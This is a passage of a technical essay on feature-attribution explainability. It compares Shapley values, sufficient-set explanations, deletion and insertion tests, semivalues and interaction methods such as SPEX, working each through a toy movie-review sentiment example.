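One reply is that the two measures answer different questions. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) itself distinguishes answering a "Why?" question from measuring relative importance. It also defines "misleading" as failing to respect relevance, so the counts measure how often two notions of importance disagree, and a defender of Shapley values can accept all of them.

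The reply works less well for people who act on the ranking. A reviewer who wants to lower the score of 0.9 and starts with the second most important word will delete "nice", and the score will stay the same. Deleting "very", which ranks last, lowers the score to 0.7. Huang and Marques-Silva worry about this kind of mistake in medicine, where a doctor may examine the wrong feature first.

Averaging can also hide a feature that decides the outcome. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, describe a model with two features, each 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is 1.5 when feature 2 is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. When both features are 1, feature 1 guarantees the output of 1, but its Shapley value is 0. Fixing it first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, fixing it second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, and the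 two changes cancel. Feature 2 gets a Shapley value of 0.25, although it cannot change the output when feature 1 is 1.

When removing a word means deleting it, positive and negative changes can't cancel out in the Shapley value of "very" or "good", because adding a word to the movie sentence never lowers the score.

### Corrected scores

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values in explanation fundamentally flawed. By 2024, Létoffé and colleagues had kept Shapley's formula and attributed the flaw to the scores that people put into it. They replaced v(S) with a score that is 1 if the words in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. A feature's corrected Shapley value is then 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

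For the 0.9, only combinations containing both "very" and "good" count as 1. Whichever of the two is added second gets the credit, so each has a corrected score of 1/2 and "nice" has 0, which expresses the set explanation in numbers.

The corrected scores are harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. *The Explanation Game* (2025) develops the approach further, and the tool nuSHAP estimates the corrected scores by sampling orders. For complex models, nuSHAP checks each guarantee only against a sample of inputs, so an untested input could still violate it.

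In the 2026 comparison, Létoffé and colleagues measured how far nuSHAP and SHAP agreed on the top five features, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, 0.41 on spam emails and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the tools have essentially no correlation, which overstates their disagreement on the irises. Low agreement doesn't show which ranking is better, since the tools estimate different quantities.

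Corrected scores depend on how close a score must be to 0.9 to count as the same prediction. Létoffé and colleagues allow for a tolerance, and in the movie sentence it changes the ranking:

| Outcome to guarantee | "good" | "nice" | "very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.9 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Score of at least 0.7 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Score of at least 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, "nice" ranks first because it secures 0.7 alone, while "very" and "good" do so only together. With a tolerance of 0.3, "very" becomes irrelevant.

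The ordinary Shapley values turn out to be a weighted sum of these three rows. Reaching 0.6 accounts for the first 0.6 of the score, going on to 0.7 for another 0.1, and going on to 0.9 for the last 0.2:

- "good": 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/6 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.417
- "nice": 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.367
- "very": 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 1/6 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.117

"Nice" outranks "very" because two thirds of the full 0.9 score lies below 0.6, where "very" is irrelevant by Marques-Silva and Huang's own test. Their objection is right about the last 0.2 of the score, but the ranking reflects the whole score. This reconciliation works only if adding a word never lowers the score. It fails for the two-feature model, whose output can overshoot to 1.5, and the Shapley value of 0 for that model's deciding feature remains hard to defend.

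## When the order "good", "nice", "very" can be justified

Camburu and colleagues rank the words "good", "nice", "very" before averaging anything, by looking at which word the model relies on when another is missing. Without "good", "nice" can keep the score at 0.7 but "very" can't.

This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't justify removing "good" first. Removing "very" first also leaves 0.7. If we always remove the word whose removal lowers the score most, and break this tie by choosing "very", then "nice" goes next, leaving 0.6, and "good" goes last. The resulting order, "very", "nice", "good", is the reverse of the ranking.

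Considering the next removal as well breaks the tie. After "good" is removed, removing "nice" takes the score to 0, whereas after "very" is removed, no single removal takes it below 0.6. Any justification of the ranking therefore has to consider the order as a whole, not one word at a time.

### Removing words and adding them

Researchers have two standard tests for a whole order. In a *deletion test*, they remove the features from most to least important, and the score should fall quickly if the ranking is good. In an *insertion test*, they start from an empty input and add the features in the same order, and the score should rise quickly. Petsiuk and colleagues used both tests in 2018 to find which pixels led a network to classify a photograph as showing, for example, a mountain bike. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) extends the tests to models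 that return a number, as the sentiment model does.

Three words have only six orders, few enough to work out every result by hand. Each total is the sum of the three scores in its row.

| Order | Scores as words are removed | Total | Scores as words are added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good", "nice", "very" | 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 2.2 |
| "good", "very", "nice" | 0.7, 0.7, 0 | 1.4 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.4 |
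| "nice", "good", "very" | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 2.3 |
| "nice", "very", "good" | 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 1.5 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 2.3 |
| "very", "good", "nice" | 0.7, 0.7, 0 | 1.4 | 0, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 |
| "very", "nice", "good" | 0.7, 0.6, 0 | 1.3 | 0, 0.7, 0.9 | 1.6 |

Removing the words in the order "good", "nice", "very" lowers the score fastest, which supports the argument based on what the model relies on once a word is gone. But when words are added instead, this order ranks only fourth of six. The best order for adding is "good", "very", "nice", because it completes the phrase "very good" at the second step.

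The same split appears if a user may pick only two words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) defines two measures. *Sufficiency* is the loss when only the chosen features are kept, so lower is better. *Comprehensiveness* is the loss when they are removed, so higher is better. The set explanation, "very" and "good", is the best pair to keep, with a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is only 0.2 because "nice" remains. The top two words of the ranking, "good" and "nice", are the best pair to remove, with a comprehensiveness of the full 0.9, but their sufficiency is 0.2.

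### Why no ranking is best for adding words

When we rank words by importance, we assume that the best sets are nested, so the best two words include the best one. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) call this property monotonicity in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. They prove that when it holds, the order that does best on the insertion test also gives the best set of every size.

The movie sentence lacks this property. The best single word to keep is "nice", with 0.7, and the best pair is "very" and "good", with 0.9, so no order can start with the best word and then reach the best pair. The order "good", "very", "nice" has the highest total only because it starts with "good", at 0.6, instead of "nice", at 0.7, and so reaches the best pair at the second step.

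The order works better for removing words than for keeping them. Removing "good" leaves 0.7, and no other single removal leaves less. The best pair to remove is "good" and "nice". Because this pair includes the best single word, the order "good", "nice", "very" is as good as any other after every step and in total. The best case for the ranking is that a user can read from it which words to remove, for any number of words, though finding which words to keep takes a separate answer for each number. Møller and colleagues consider monotonicity unrealistic for many real models and note that any single map of importance assumes it.

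Researchers often combine the tests by subtracting the deletion total from the insertion total. The order "good", "nice", "very" then ranks first with 2.2 − 0.7 = 1.5, ahead of "nice", "good", "very" with 1.4 and "good", "very", "nice" with 1.0. Its lead in removal outweighs what it loses in addition. Compared with "good", "very", "nice", for example, it does 0.7 better at removal and 0.2 worse at addition. A lead in removal doesn't help someone who only wants to know which words to keep. Hama and colleagues prove that random orders average 0 on this measure if the deletion total also includes the starting score. With the initial 0.9 included, "good", "nice", "very" gets +0.6 and its reverse gets −0.6.

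Which order does best on deletion depends on how a paper defines deletion. The formula in Møller and colleagues removes the top-ranked features last, so deletion is insertion run backwards. If both tests replace missing features in the same way, the same order always scores best on both, and here that order would be "good", "very", "nice".

### When the Shapley order passes the tests

The dividends explain why the Shapley order does poorly when words are added. Hama and colleagues show that a dividend counts towards the insertion total from the step that adds the last word in its set. A good order therefore completes positive interactions early and negative ones late. With "good", "very", "nice", the +0.3 for "very good" enters at the second step and the −0.6 for "good" and "nice" at the third. With the Shapley order, "good", "nice", "very", the −0.6 enters at the second step and the +0.3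 at the third.

In the paper's example, three features are worth 3, 2 and 1 separately, and the first two overlap. If the overlap reduces their combined value by 1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. When the features are added in descending order of Shapley value, the values after each step sum to 11, but adding the third feature second raises the sum to 11.5. Neither measure is wrong. They differ because the Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over many sets of other features, while an insertion test uses only one of those contributions.

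The Shapley order is always best on the insertion test if the features don't interact, or if the model adds up separate effects and passes the sum through an increasing function, as logistic regression does. With only two features, it is best even if they interact. For example, in "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the order "nice", "good" matches the Shapley values and is best for both adding and removing words.

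Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, do find failures with two features, because they use a different test. They measure the absolute difference between the original prediction and the prediction from the top-ranked features. A feature whose prediction overshoots the original can then do worse than a less important one. With two features, this can happen only through overshooting, and no part of the movie sentence overshoots, since none scores above 0.9.

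Since the tests depend only on the order, one can also search for the best order directly, without computing importance values. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) does this for text. Twenty words can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so the paper uses beam search, which extends only the most promising partial orders. Møller and colleagues instead train a network to produce rankings that do well on the insertion test. Their method had the best average on the combined measure across four image classifiers, although an older method, RISE, clearly beat it on one.

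A method trained on a test should do well on that test, so a separate measure is more informative. On one classifier, replacing parts of the image in the order given by the new rankings changed the predicted class after 17% of the image was replaced on average, compared with 24% for RISE.

### How the weighting affects the order

The ranking also depends on how much weight each contribution gets. *Semivalues* are a family of measures that includes the Shapley value. Each one is a weighted average of what a word adds to each set of other words, with equal weights for sets of the same size. For three words, p₀ is the weight when no other word is present, p₁ is the weight for each case where one other word is present, and p₂ is the weight when both are present. The weights satisfy p₀ + 2p₁ + p₂ = 1.

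A formula in Bubboloni and Moretti (2026), in *Comparison games and ranking of players*, makes it easy to compare two words. It considers every set of the remaining words and asks how the score changes when one of the two words replaces the other. With three words, the third is either absent or present:

- "good" minus "nice": −0.1 × (p₀ + p₁) + 0.2 × (p₁ + p₂)
- "nice" minus "very": 0.7 × (p₀ + p₁) − 0.2 × (p₁ + p₂)

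In the first line, −0.1 is the score of "good" alone minus that of "nice" alone, and 0.2 is the score of "very good" minus that of "very" with "nice". Simplifying gives two conditions for the order "good", "nice", "very":

- "good" beats "nice" when p₁ + 2p₂ is greater than p₀.
- "nice" beats "very" when 7p₀ + 5p₁ is greater than 2p₂.

| Weighting | p₀ | p₁ | p₂ | "good" | "nice" | "very" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
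| Single words only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.417 | 0.367 | 0.117 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.425 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values meet both conditions. Scoring each word on its own ranks "nice" first. The leave-one-out effect ranks "good" and "very" equally, with "nice" last.

The order "good", "nice", "very" doesn't depend on using the exact Shapley weights. If the leave-one-out contribution gets less than 5/9 of the total weight, "nice" stays ahead of "very" however the rest is divided. If it gets more than 7/9, "very" is always ahead. About 68% of all possible weightings give the order "good", "nice", "very" if we treat them as equally likely, though there is no particular reason to do so.

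*FW-Shapley* (2025) uses a version of the Shapley value with two adjustable parameters. Increasing one gives more weight to small sets, and increasing the other gives more weight to large sets. Usually only one is increased and the other is fixed at 1. Setting both to 1 gives the ordinary Shapley value. For the movie sentence, the order "good", "nice", "very" holds until the parameter for small sets reaches 2, when "nice" ties with "good", or the parameter for large sets reaches 3.5, when "very" ties with "nice".

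The ranking doesn't change either if the calculation treats "very good" as a phrase and restricts the orders in which words arrive. The Owen value, one of the measures that *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares, does this by keeping the members of a group together. If "very" and "good" form a group, "nice" can come before or after both but not between them. That leaves four of the six orders, and the averages over them are 0.425 for "good", 0.35 for "nice" and 0.125 for "very".

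### Choosing a weighting

The usual argument for Shapley's weights is efficiency, the axiom that the values must add up to the score. The Banzhaf values add up to 0.925, but the score is 0.9. Kwon and Zou think efficiency matters little for a ranking, because doubling every value changes the total but not the order. That seems right, though anyone who wants to divide the 0.9 between the words still needs efficiency.

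Other axioms support other measures. Naudot and colleagues consider *counterfactuality*, which requires a feature's value to be positive, zero or negative according to whether removing that feature alone lowers the score, leaves it unchanged or raises it. The leave-one-out effect satisfies this by definition. The Shapley value violates it in the movie sentence, because "nice" gets 0.367 even though removing it doesn't change the score. This can't happen if adding a feature always raises the score, but in the four-rule model adding a word sometimes leaves the score unchanged.

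The leave-one-out effect fails a different requirement, *success*. This requires at least one feature to get a nonzero value unless the score is 0 for every set of features. In "A nice film with a nice cast", removing any single word, including either "nice", leaves the score at 0.7, so every word gets 0. The Shapley and Banzhaf values meet the requirement whenever adding a feature never lowers the score.

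Kwon and Zou propose learning the weights from a goal the user sets. In one simulation, they use a model that sums 100 equally correlated features, and measure how much of the prediction is still missing as they add the top-ranked features. The total is 1.65 for Shapley values, 1.49 for leave-one-out effects and 0.77 for the learned weights. The leave-one-out effects were also the hardest to estimate accurately, which is one reason not to rely on them alone.

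*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) reviews similar work on valuing training examples, where Banzhaf's weights can be more robust to noisy scores. The four-rule model has no noise, so only the goal matters. If the goal is to recover the 0.9 from as few words as possible, the learned weights should emphasize the leave-one-out contribution most, and "very" moves ahead of "nice". If the goal is to lower the score quickly, Shapley values, which weight all subset sizes equally, already give the best order. Kwon and Zou say that researchers don't agree on how to evaluate attributions and that different users may want different things from them.

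### Splitting the score into levels

The three score levels described in the reply to the relevance objection help identify what the ranking explains. "Good" or "nice" is enough to reach 0.6, "nice" or "very good" is enough to reach 0.7, and only "very good" reaches 0.9. The set explains why the score is 0.9 rather than 0.7, which involves only the top level, while the ranking explains why it is 0.9 rather than 0, which involves all three.

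One can ask about other scores in the same way, by counting only the part of the 0.9 that lies above the comparison score.

| Question | "good" | "nice" | "very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why 0.9 and not 0? | 0.417 | 0.367 | 0.117 |
| Why 0.9 and not 0.5? | 0.167 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| Why 0.9 and not 0.6? | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Why 0.9 and not 0.7? | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

"Nice" ranks above "very" when the comparison score is below 0.5, ties with it at 0.5, and ranks below it at higher scores. The order "good", "nice", "very" therefore suits a reader who wants to know why the model scored the review as favourable instead of neutral, but not one comparing it with a review that scored 0.7. For that comparison, "very" and "good" are the words to look at.

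The ranking also depends on the scores in the rules, which set the sizes of the levels. "Good" leads "nice" by half of the top level minus half of the middle one, or (0.2 − 0.1)/2 = 0.05. "Nice" leads "very" by half of the two lower levels combined minus half of the top one, or (0.6 + 0.1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.25. The order therefore holds only if the step from "nice" to "very good" is larger than the step from "good" to "nice" but smaller than the full score of "nice".

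A small change to one rule can make the first condition false. If "nice" scored 0.8 instead of 0.7, the Shapley values would be 0.383 for "good", 0.433 for "nice" and 0.083 for "very", so "nice" would rank first. The smallest sufficient set for 0.9 would still be {"very", "good"}, because the set depends only on which versions of the sentence reach 0.9, while the ranking also depends on how far below 0.9 the others score.

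### Ranking without measuring distances

All these calculations treat a gap of 0.1 as the same amount of sentiment anywhere on the scale. Camburu and colleagues assume this explicitly. For many real models, though, one might trust only the order of the scores, not the distances between them.

Aleandri, Fritz and Moretti (2024), in *Desirability and social rankings*, study rankings that use only the order of the scores. They start from *desirability*. One word is more desirable than another if putting it in the other's place never lowers the score, whatever the remaining words are, and sometimes raises it. "Good" is more desirable than "very" because it scores higher alone (0.6 against 0) and the same next to "nice" (0.7 for both).

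"Nice" can't be placed this way. It ranks above both "very" and "good" when no other word is present, but below "very" when "good" is present and below "good" when "very" is present. The scores alone therefore put "good" above "very", but the position of "nice" depends on the choice of rule.

Aleandri and colleagues examine several rules for completing such a ranking. One, the *CP-majority*, counts each comparison as a vote. "Good" and "nice" tie at one vote each, as do "nice" and "very", but "good" beats "very" by one vote to none. The result is not a ranking, because "nice" ties with both "good" and "very", which do not tie with each other.

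Another rule, *lex-cel*, ranks words by how often they appear in the highest-scoring sets. The sets {"good", "very"} and {"good", "nice", "very"} both score 0.9. "Good" and "very" are in both, and "nice" is in only one, so "nice" comes last. "Good" and "very" also tie at 0.7, with one set each, but "good" ranks higher because it scores 0.6 alone, while "very" scores 0. This gives "good", "very", "nice", the best order for adding words. A dual version of the rule penalises words for appearing in the lowest-scoring sets, which gives "nice", "good", "very".

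None of these rules produces the ranking "good", "nice", "very". That ranking depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, and in particular on 0.6 being more than half of 0.9.

### Turning sufficient sets into scores

It is also possible to start from the sufficient sets and arrive at a ranking. Biradar and colleagues give three ways to convert a collection of abductive explanations, the sets that guarantee a prediction, into a score for each feature:

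- The *Holler-Packel index* counts the sets that contain the feature.
- The *Deegan-Packel index* divides one point equally among the members of each set and adds up what the feature receives.
- The *responsibility index*, which came up earlier with interchangeable words, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set that contains the feature.

The indices can rank the same words differently. Suppose one word is enough by itself, and another belongs to two sets of three words. The Holler-Packel index gives them 1 and 2, so the second word ranks higher. The first word ranks higher under the Deegan-Packel index, which gives them 1 and 2/3, and under the responsibility index, which gives them 1 and 1/3.

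The responsibility index can fail to distinguish a word that is in every sufficient set from one that is in only some. The beer review "Tastes good, refreshing" has two sufficient sets, each pairing "Tastes" with one opinion word. The Holler-Packel index gives "Tastes" 2 and each opinion word 1, and the Deegan-Packel index gives them 1 and 1/2. Both rank "Tastes" higher because the score depends on it whichever opinion word remains. The responsibility index gives all three words 1/2 because each set has two members.

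All three indices give 0 to any feature that appears in no set. For a score of exactly 0.9, they therefore give "nice" 0, and they tie "very" with "good". But Biradar and colleagues define the indices for models with yes-or-no outputs, so one can also apply them to each level of the score separately. Each cell below lists the values for "good", "nice" and "very" in that order, and the last column weights the levels by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6.

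| Index | Score of 0.9 | At least 0.7 | At least 0.6 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.30 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.15 |
| Responsibility | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.15 |

Every index gives the order "good", "nice", "very", the same as the Shapley values. This strongly supports the ranking as an answer to "Why 0.9 and not 0?", because these indices use only sufficient sets. Even someone who accepts only sufficient sets as explanations would therefore rank "nice" above "very" when explaining the whole score and not just its last 0.2.

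*Lexicographic Ranking based on Minimal Winning Coalitions* (2022) orders players by how many minimal sets of each size contain them. For the movie sentence, it also puts "nice" last for a score of 0.9 and first for a score of at least 0.7. It produces an order without numbers, so its results can't be added up across the levels.

The Deegan-Packel sums come to 1.6, above the score of 0.9. Dividing each level's values by the number of sets at that level gives 0.425 for "good", 0.35 for "nice" and 0.125 for "very", which sum to 0.9 and keep the same order. However, Biradar and colleagues prove that forcing the values for a prediction to sum to 1 conflicts with another of their requirements, that a feature's score should depend only on the sets that contain it. For a score of at least 0.6, "good" would get 1 if it were the only sufficient word but 1/2 if "nice" were also sufficient, even though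 the set containing "good" is the same in both cases.

Biradar and colleagues also tested the indices on models built to deceive explanation methods. One model predicts whether a defendant is high-risk, using race alone for realistic inputs but two unrelated features for inputs that look artificial. SHAP and LIME, another popular attribution method, can miss the bias because they replace features, which creates many artificial inputs.

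SHAP ranked race first for 42% of the defendants in the version designed to fool it. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices did so for 87%, and the responsibility index for 95%. In a separate version designed to fool LIME, LIME never ranked race in its top three.

The responsibility index looks best here partly because the test allowed ties. In the SHAP version, the index also ranked each of the two unrelated features first, often tied with race, for about 61% of the defendants. The Holler-Packel index did so for only about 15%, so it separated race from the other features much more clearly.

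## Joint and interchangeable words in trained models

A trained network has no list of rules to consult, and nobody can write out its full table of scores for a long review, because a text of 300 words has 2³⁰⁰ masked versions. Researchers therefore run the network on a small sample of these versions and infer the interactions from the results.

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) did this for a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language model. They used 160 film reviews, the shortest with 8 to 15 words and the longest with more than 1,000. They masked a word by replacing it with the placeholder that the network uses for unknown words. They explained the network's logit for "positive", a number that rises with its confidence in that label.

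The running example in the SPEX paper is "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the prediction from positive to negative. Methods that score each word separately give both "never" and "fails" positive values, so "fails" looks like praise. SPEX instead credits the two words jointly.

The method assumes that only a few sets of words interact strongly. It looks for them with a Fourier transform, which gives every set of words T a coefficient:

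F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × v(S)

The sum covers every set S of kept words, and n is the number of words. A pair's average interaction over all combinations of the other words is four times its coefficient. In the movie sentence, the coefficient for "very" and "good" is 0.0625, so their average interaction is 0.25, halfway between their interactions with and without "nice".

Calculating the sum directly would require the model's output for every masked version. SPEX instead chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. A set of words with a large coefficient produces a distinctive pattern of plus and minus signs across the results, and decoding that pattern identifies the words.

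Kang and colleagues then used the interactions to predict the model's output for 10,000 random masks of each text. On long inputs from the film reviews and two question-answering datasets, the predictions were up to 20% better than those of single-word methods. Some older interaction indices did about as well on short reviews, but they check every possible group of words up to a chosen size, which makes them too slow beyond about 20 words.

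The movie sentence shows how such a gain can arise. The measure is R², the share of the variation in the scores that an explanation reproduces. These values are calculated from the eight scores.

| What the explanation adds up | R² |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.62 |
| Best-fitting weight for each word | 0.73 |
| Best-fitting weights, plus "very" with "good" | 0.77 |
| Best-fitting weights, plus "good" with "nice" | 0.96 |
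| Best-fitting weights, plus both pairs | 0.997 |

The overlap between "good" and "nice" improves the reconstruction far more than the phrase "very good", which produces the 0.9. So when interactions help to reconstruct a real network's scores, the gain may come from phrases like "very good", but it could also come mostly from words that duplicate each other.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to examine a language model's mistake. They told GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, that a runaway trolley was heading away from five people, and asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned the famous version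 of the puzzle too well. That is plausible, but an interaction can't show where the model got a pattern from.

### Larger interactions and their subsets

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a text with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold by using the fact that when a large group of words interacts, its smaller subsets usually have large coefficients too.

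To measure the regularity, they listed the sets of words with the largest coefficients for a text, dropped one word at a time from each set, and counted how often the smaller set was also on the list. The rate was above 80% for 20 samples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task.

This doesn't mean the words in a group also work alone. Suppose a model returned 0.8 for any text with both "very" and "good" and 0 for everything else. Neither word would have any effect without the other, yet the Fourier coefficients of "very", "good" and the pair would all have size 0.2. So we would expect a high rate even if the network's words were purely joint.

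ProxySPEX runs the network on random masks, trains decision trees to predict the results, and calculates the coefficients from the trees. Trees suit the task because they add one condition at a time, so they tend to find a small set of words before a larger one that contains it. For reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set of coefficients.

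Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with the LASSO, a standard method that fits one weight per word and sets most of the weights to zero. ProxySPEX reconstructed the outputs about 15–25% better across four datasets. Removing the features it selected also changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected by single-word methods. The movie sentence would show no such gain, because single-word weights already select "good" and then "nice", the best pair to remove.

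### AND and OR interactions

Dividends describe "good" and "nice" awkwardly, as two positive effects and a correction of −0.6. It seems more natural to say that either word is enough. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore use two kinds of interaction in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*. An *AND interaction*, such as "very" and "good", adds its effect only if all its words are present. An *OR interaction*, such as "good" or "nice", adds its effect if at least one is present.

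With both kinds available, the four-rule model's scores for the movie sentence become:

score = 0.6 × ("good" OR "nice") + 0.1 × "nice" + 0.3 × ("very" AND "good") − 0.1 × ("very" AND "good" AND "nice")

The formula above gives the same eight scores as the dividends, so the scores can't determine which description is right. The method therefore chooses the simpler one. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) describes how to split every score into an AND part and an OR part so that the total size of the effects is as small as possible. Ignoring signs, the dividends total 2.3 and the formula's effects total 1.1. Preferring small totals is sensible, but it is the researchers' choice rather than a property of the network.

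Lou and colleagues applied the method to language models that predict the next word of a text. They picked ten meaningful words at random from each prompt, which gives 2,046 possible interactions. They report that usually only 50 to 150 of these matter. In one prompt, "strong" and "spatial" together raised the score for "variation" by 0.87. In another, an OR interaction between "fly" and "airspace" lowered the score for "rules" by 0.53.

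*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) finds that few interactions matter in image classifiers and 3D shape networks as well, and that model size makes little difference. It attributes this partly to the condition that, on average, confidence must not fall as more of the input becomes visible. The movie sentence meets this condition, since its average score rises from 0 with no words kept to 0.43 with one, 0.77 with two and 0.9 with three.

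Different models also have some interactions in common. Lou and colleagues counted an interaction as shared if it mattered in both models and had the same sign. Between the more advanced models they tested, shared interactions accounted for 61–77% of the prediction score. (They summarise this as more than two thirds, which the lower figure doesn't support.)

The percentage makes the models look more alike than a simple count would. Each model had only 2 to 22 shared interactions, compared with 58 to 78 unshared ones. The unshared effects largely cancelled one another before the comparison, so they had little effect on the percentage. The researchers also chose a next word that both models rated as likely, which favours agreement. Since a single word counts as an interaction here, two models can share many interactions without sharing any phrases.

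### Instability and the model's reasoning

Interactions between words can change a great deal when a prompt's wording barely changes. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions and made trivial edits to the surrounding text, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". They left the question and options unchanged, and compared the interactions between the words in them before and after the edits.

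When the edit changed the model's answer, about half of the important interactions reversed sign, and only 2.7–6.8% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most interactions either reversed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the effect of "lay" with "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

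Qin and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability in the models. They found less of it in larger models, in models with supervised fine-tuning, and in prompts that included worked examples. In each case the improvement came mainly from interactions that involve only a few words, and these interactions were already the most stable.

The measurement could produce much of the same pattern. Kang and colleagues warn that AND interactions can amplify small variations in the scores, and they prefer the Fourier transform for this reason. The effect of a four-word set adds and subtracts 16 scores, so if the scores have independent, equally large errors, the error in the effect is four times as large, and for a ten-word set it is 32 times as large. Large sets would therefore look unstable even if an edit to the prompt shifted every score only slightly and at random. A Fourier coefficient averages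 the scores, which makes the error smaller.

The case for treating interactions as the model's reasoning depends heavily on a theorem that the interactions reproduce the model's score for every masked version of the input. Qin and colleagues conclude from it that interactions constitute the model's internal logic. But the theorem is an identity, so any table of 1,024 numbers, even random ones, has a set of dividends that reproduces it exactly, just as the dividends for the movie sentence reproduce its eight scores. The 2024 paper on legal judgments states more carefully that the theorem "partially guarantees" that one can "roughly consider" interactions to be inference patterns.

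However, 50 to 150 effects are enough to describe the scores, which is a real discovery because random numbers would need far more. Even so, a short formula for the scores doesn't have to match how the model computes them, as in the four-rule model.

The legal paper shows why the interpretation matters. In one case, Andy chased and bit someone, while Bob hit someone with a shovel and caused a death. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers labelled the phrases in such cases as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden for judging a particular defendant. The paper concludes that over half of the interactions in the language models it tested were clearly unreasonable, even when the models judged correctly.

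Its scoring rule is strict, though. An AND interaction counts as unreliable if it contains any forbidden phrase, and phrases describing Bob's actions are forbidden in judging Andy. Yet Bob having caused the death is arguably a good reason to convict Andy of assault and not of something worse.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) discusses *self-repair*, in which other components of a network compensate when researchers switch one off, making it look unimportant. The paper identifies a new source of self-repair in attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of its input. The weights always sum to 1, so when one falls, the others rise. If masking a word has a similar effect, two words could look interchangeable, as in an OR interaction, because of how the network distributes its weights, even if their meanings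 are unrelated.

### A network that selects its words

To check these methods, researchers need a trained network for which they already know part of what the method should find. Baniecki and colleagues compare interactions in Google's Gemma 3 models with combinations that people marked, such as "vegan" and "honey butter" in a question about a recipe. Agreement with people is not enough, because a model may give the right answer for other reasons.

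In 2019, Camburu and colleagues avoided this problem with a network in two parts. One part selects some of the words in a beer review, and the other predicts the rating from the selected words alone, so a word that isn't selected can't directly affect the predicted rating. They drew the reviews from a collection of about 100,000 and used separate networks for appearance, aroma and palate.

It can still affect the rating indirectly. The two parts train together, and nothing forces a selected word to stand only for itself. Camburu and colleagues illustrate the problem with these rules:

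- If the text contains "very good", select "very" and return 1.
- If it contains "not good", select "not" and return 0.1.
- If it contains "good", select "good" and return 0.8.
- Otherwise, select nothing and return 0.5.

For "The movie was very good", the second part receives only "very" and returns 1. "Good" is essential, but the network conveys its presence by selecting "very". Camburu and colleagues call this a *handshake*. An explanation that named only the selected word would leave out "good".

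Their filter runs the network again on the selected words alone. If it selects the same words the second time, those words are enough for the prediction, and the review stays in the test. In the example, the network receives "very", selects nothing and returns 0.5, so the filter discards the review. The filter removed 15.9% of the reviews for appearance, 39.2% for palate and 72.0% for aroma. A discarded review did not necessarily contain a handshake, because the second selection might only have dropped an unimportant "the".

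The test also needs words that definitely matter. Camburu and colleagues kept a review only if it had a selected word whose removal alone changed the rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two filters together left about 23% of the reviews for appearance, 20% for palate and 12% for aroma. The test therefore covers the clearest cases and excludes reviews in which every important word has a substitute, since no single removal would change the rating.

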